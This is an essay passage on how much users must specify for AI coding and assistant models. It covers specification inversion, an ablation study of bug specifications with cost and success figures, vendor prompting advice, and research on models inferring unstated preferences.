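Two properties are enough to specify sorting numbers, but a real application has thousands of behaviours, many of which nobody has considered. Livshits argues that a complete formal specification of such an application is often much harder and longer to write than the application itself, and calls this "specification inversion". Programmers normally work out what they want while writing the code, and they lose that way of thinking if they have to specify everything first. A verified program also has to work with databases and other software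 that nobody has verified.

Livshits gives no measurements, and the argument applies only to complete specifications. A single rule that no two meetings may overlap is easy to state and rules out a whole class of mistakes. AI can also help write formal properties and prove that a program satisfies them. The user must still judge whether the properties express what they meant, which many people find harder in mathematics than in English.

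### Do stronger models need less detail?

Smékal's August 2026 study tested how much of a specification a capable coding agent needs. The full specification of each bug had eight sections and was 563 to 938 tokens long. Smékal removed one section at a time, or nearly everything, and ran each version 15 times at each of three settings for how much the model thinks. Including the versions with pasted test output and those that gave away the solution, the study had 2,700 runs.

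| What Smékal removed | Change in cost | Change in turns | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the header and user story | +29.7% | +16.4% | −1.9 points |
| Everything except the header, requirements and success criteria | +26.4% | +16.0% | −1.5 points |
| Examples of inputs and expected results | +11.6% | +7.0% | −0.2 points |
| Functional requirements | −2.4% | −0.6% | −0.1 points |
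| Success criteria | −5.4% | −1.6% | −0.6 points |

None of the cuts credibly changed the share of bugs the agent solved. Only the cut to a bare user story credibly raised cost, with a 90% interval of 5.1% to 58.7%, though the 95% interval just includes zero. The increase ranged from 13% on one bug to 115% on another.

The wording of the description had a smaller proportional effect on cost when the model reasoned more. At the lowest reasoning setting, the most expensive description cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest, compared with 1.61 times at the highest. Smékal's explanation is that a model on a low setting has to do extra reasoning to recover missing details, whereas on a high setting it reasons at length anyway. The gap in money still grew, because average spending rose from about 12 cents a run to 56 cents.

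These amounts are small compared with the cost of a developer's time. On the most expensive bug, the median run cost $1.16, so a 30% saving would be about 35 cents. That wouldn't justify spending five minutes writing extra sections, unless the agent will reuse the specification many times.

The finding about success is weaker than it looks. Smékal tested one model on only five bugs, and the agent solved four of them at least 98% of the time, so extra detail could hardly have helped. The short version also kept much of the intent. For one bug, it still included the fault, why it mattered and how to check the fix. Smékal removed explanation but never a requirement that only the user could supply. When other researchers did leave out such requirements, as in the meeting-time experiment or the tests of agents with missing limits, the results were much worse.

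AI companies' advice has moved towards shorter prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that people can often write less than they did for earlier models if they describe the result and leave the method open. It warns that old prompts tend to spell out too much of the process, which can make answers mechanical. Anthropic removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its own product, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

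These companies mostly recommend cutting instructions about how to work. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly, and tells developers to define what counts as success and when the model should stop. So the advice is to say less about the steps but still describe the result. Both companies benefit from presenting their models as easy to use. A coding evaluation also can't show whether a particular developer would have preferred fewer comments.

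### What better inference can and cannot replace

The best argument that users will have to specify less is that most requirements are shared. Nearly everyone wants code that runs and a toast that respects the guest of honour. A model can learn such conventions from other people's work, and Yang and colleagues found that a stronger model met more unstated requirements. As models get better at this, users can stop writing down what any competent person would assume.

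Even a stronger model can only guess at a preference that has left no trace in the prompt, the files or the system's memory. Suppose 70% of the people who might send a given request want jokes about golf, and 30% want a speech about friendship. If the model has no other information and gives one answer, it can be right for at most 70% of them, however intelligent it is.

"No trace" is a demanding condition, though, and a stronger model may find clues that a weaker one misses. For example, old emails might show that the user and Taylor never mention golf. It is still unclear how much hidden intent models can recover this way. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), Gemma-4-26B correctly inferred between 33% and 49% of people's unstated goals across four kinds of planning problem, such as stacking blocks. Gemma is a mid-sized open model, so the strongest models may well do better.

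Larger models also had trouble in *Beyond expert users* (2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as shopping assistants. All five did well at finding the right product when they had the user's complete preferences, but none did as well when they had to learn the preferences through conversation. The simulated users were designed to form some of their preferences during the conversation, as people do, so they could not always answer a direct question.

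Better models may also lead people to hand over larger tasks, which contain more decisions. If a task leaves ten decisions to a model that guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, the user can expect one wrong guess. If a better model guesses correctly 95% of the time but the task now has 40 decisions, the user can expect two. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes something similar from its author's experience. The author says that the more work the model does, the more often it has to guess what the author wants, and that Fable is the first model with which the author's ability to clarify these points limits the quality of the work.

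The evidence that companies encourage larger tasks is stronger than the evidence that users in general have adopted them. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* invites people to start with as little as an idea and let the model do long pieces of work by itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, OpenAI published its advice for everyday users shortly after launching a product that can spend hours on a complex project. Some of the developers Agarwal and colleagues interviewed reported giving agents larger or longer tasks with less supervision, but they were enthusiasts for the method.

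Users can take on larger tasks without doing more work overall. Someone who spends an hour specifying a whole website may once have spent three hours specifying its pages one at a time. Jahani and colleagues assume that the task stays the same in their formula, in which a capable enough model requires less effort from the user. The effort needed for any given result can therefore fall while the average request gets longer.

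Users also have to learn what each new model will do unasked. Ziems and colleagues note that uncertainty about what AI can do has remained a problem even as models have improved. Anthropic publishes a separate guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, on how that model and a related one differ from their predecessors, for example in how they follow instructions and use memory.
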